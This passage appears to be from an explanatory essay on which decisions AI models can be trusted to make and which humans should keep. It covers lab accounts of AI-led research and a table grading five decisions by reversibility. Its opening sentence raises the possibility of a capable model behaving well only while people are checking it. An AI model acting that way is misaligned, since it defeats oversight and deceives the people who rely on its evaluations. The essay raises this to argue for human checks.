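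Both cases depend on knowing that the AI is trustworthy, and a highly capable model might behave well only while people are checking it. Some people also predict a handover without wanting one. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option. Ball told Axios that the view is very common in AI safety circles, but that only some who hold it think a handover would be good. Amodei's denial makes his own position clear but doesn't show what his employees expect to happen.

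### Who sets research priorities

An AI laboratory's choice of research projects is a strategic decision because results take months or years and the projects determine what later models can do. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days and wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Anthropic used its own models for that estimate, and leading a project doesn't necessarily mean choosing it. In his November statement, which NDTV Profit reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic did not think Claude could safely build one frontier model after another by itself, without real human oversight or understanding.

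These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check them. If a model ranks a hundred possible projects and the researchers always start with the top five, people set the priorities only in name. A laboratory could publish how often its researchers chose projects the model had ranked low, and whether those projects did worse. It could also have researchers write their own list before they see the model's.

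### Five decisions

These arguments apply more strongly to some decisions than to others. A delivery company can let a model choose its routes because drivers report problems the same day and nearly everyone wants parcels to arrive quickly and cheaply. A price change is almost as easy to reverse, but a shop can lose customers before it notices the mistake, so the owners could let the model change prices within a range they set. For a market entry, a model can draft plans and forecast sales, but the owners should choose how much to risk and what result would make them stop.

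A dismissal affects fewer people than a price change but usually does each of them far more harm. An employer can offer the job back but cannot undo the months without pay. In 2026, California banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. This fits the arguments about consent and answerability well, because an employee can ask a manager for reasons and dispute them. The law will help most where the manager investigates the case independently. A manager who reads only the model's summary may repeat its mistake and have little to add when the employee objects.

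A national commitment, such as a promise to defend an ally, binds millions of people who disagree about what it is worth. Other countries plan around the promise, so breaking it can be as dangerous as keeping it. The decision to use nuclear weapons is the extreme case, since nobody can reverse it.

| Decision | Can people reverse it? | Can they check the result? | Do they agree on the goal? | How many people does it affect? | Who should decide? |
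|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery route | Yes, the same day | Yes, within hours | Mostly | A driver and some customers | The model, within safety rules |
| Price change | Usually, at some cost | Partly, within weeks | Mostly, inside the company | Hundreds or thousands, slightly | The model, within limits that people set |
| Market entry | Only at a high cost | Poorly, after years | Often not, even among owners | Owners, staff and suppliers | People, using the model's options and forecasts |
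| Dismissal | Only in part | Partly, since people can check the stated reasons | Often not | One employee and their family, severely | A manager who knows the case and can change the decision |
| National commitment | Rarely, and other countries may not forgive it | Hardly at all | No | Millions, including future citizens | Elected leaders, after public debate where possible |
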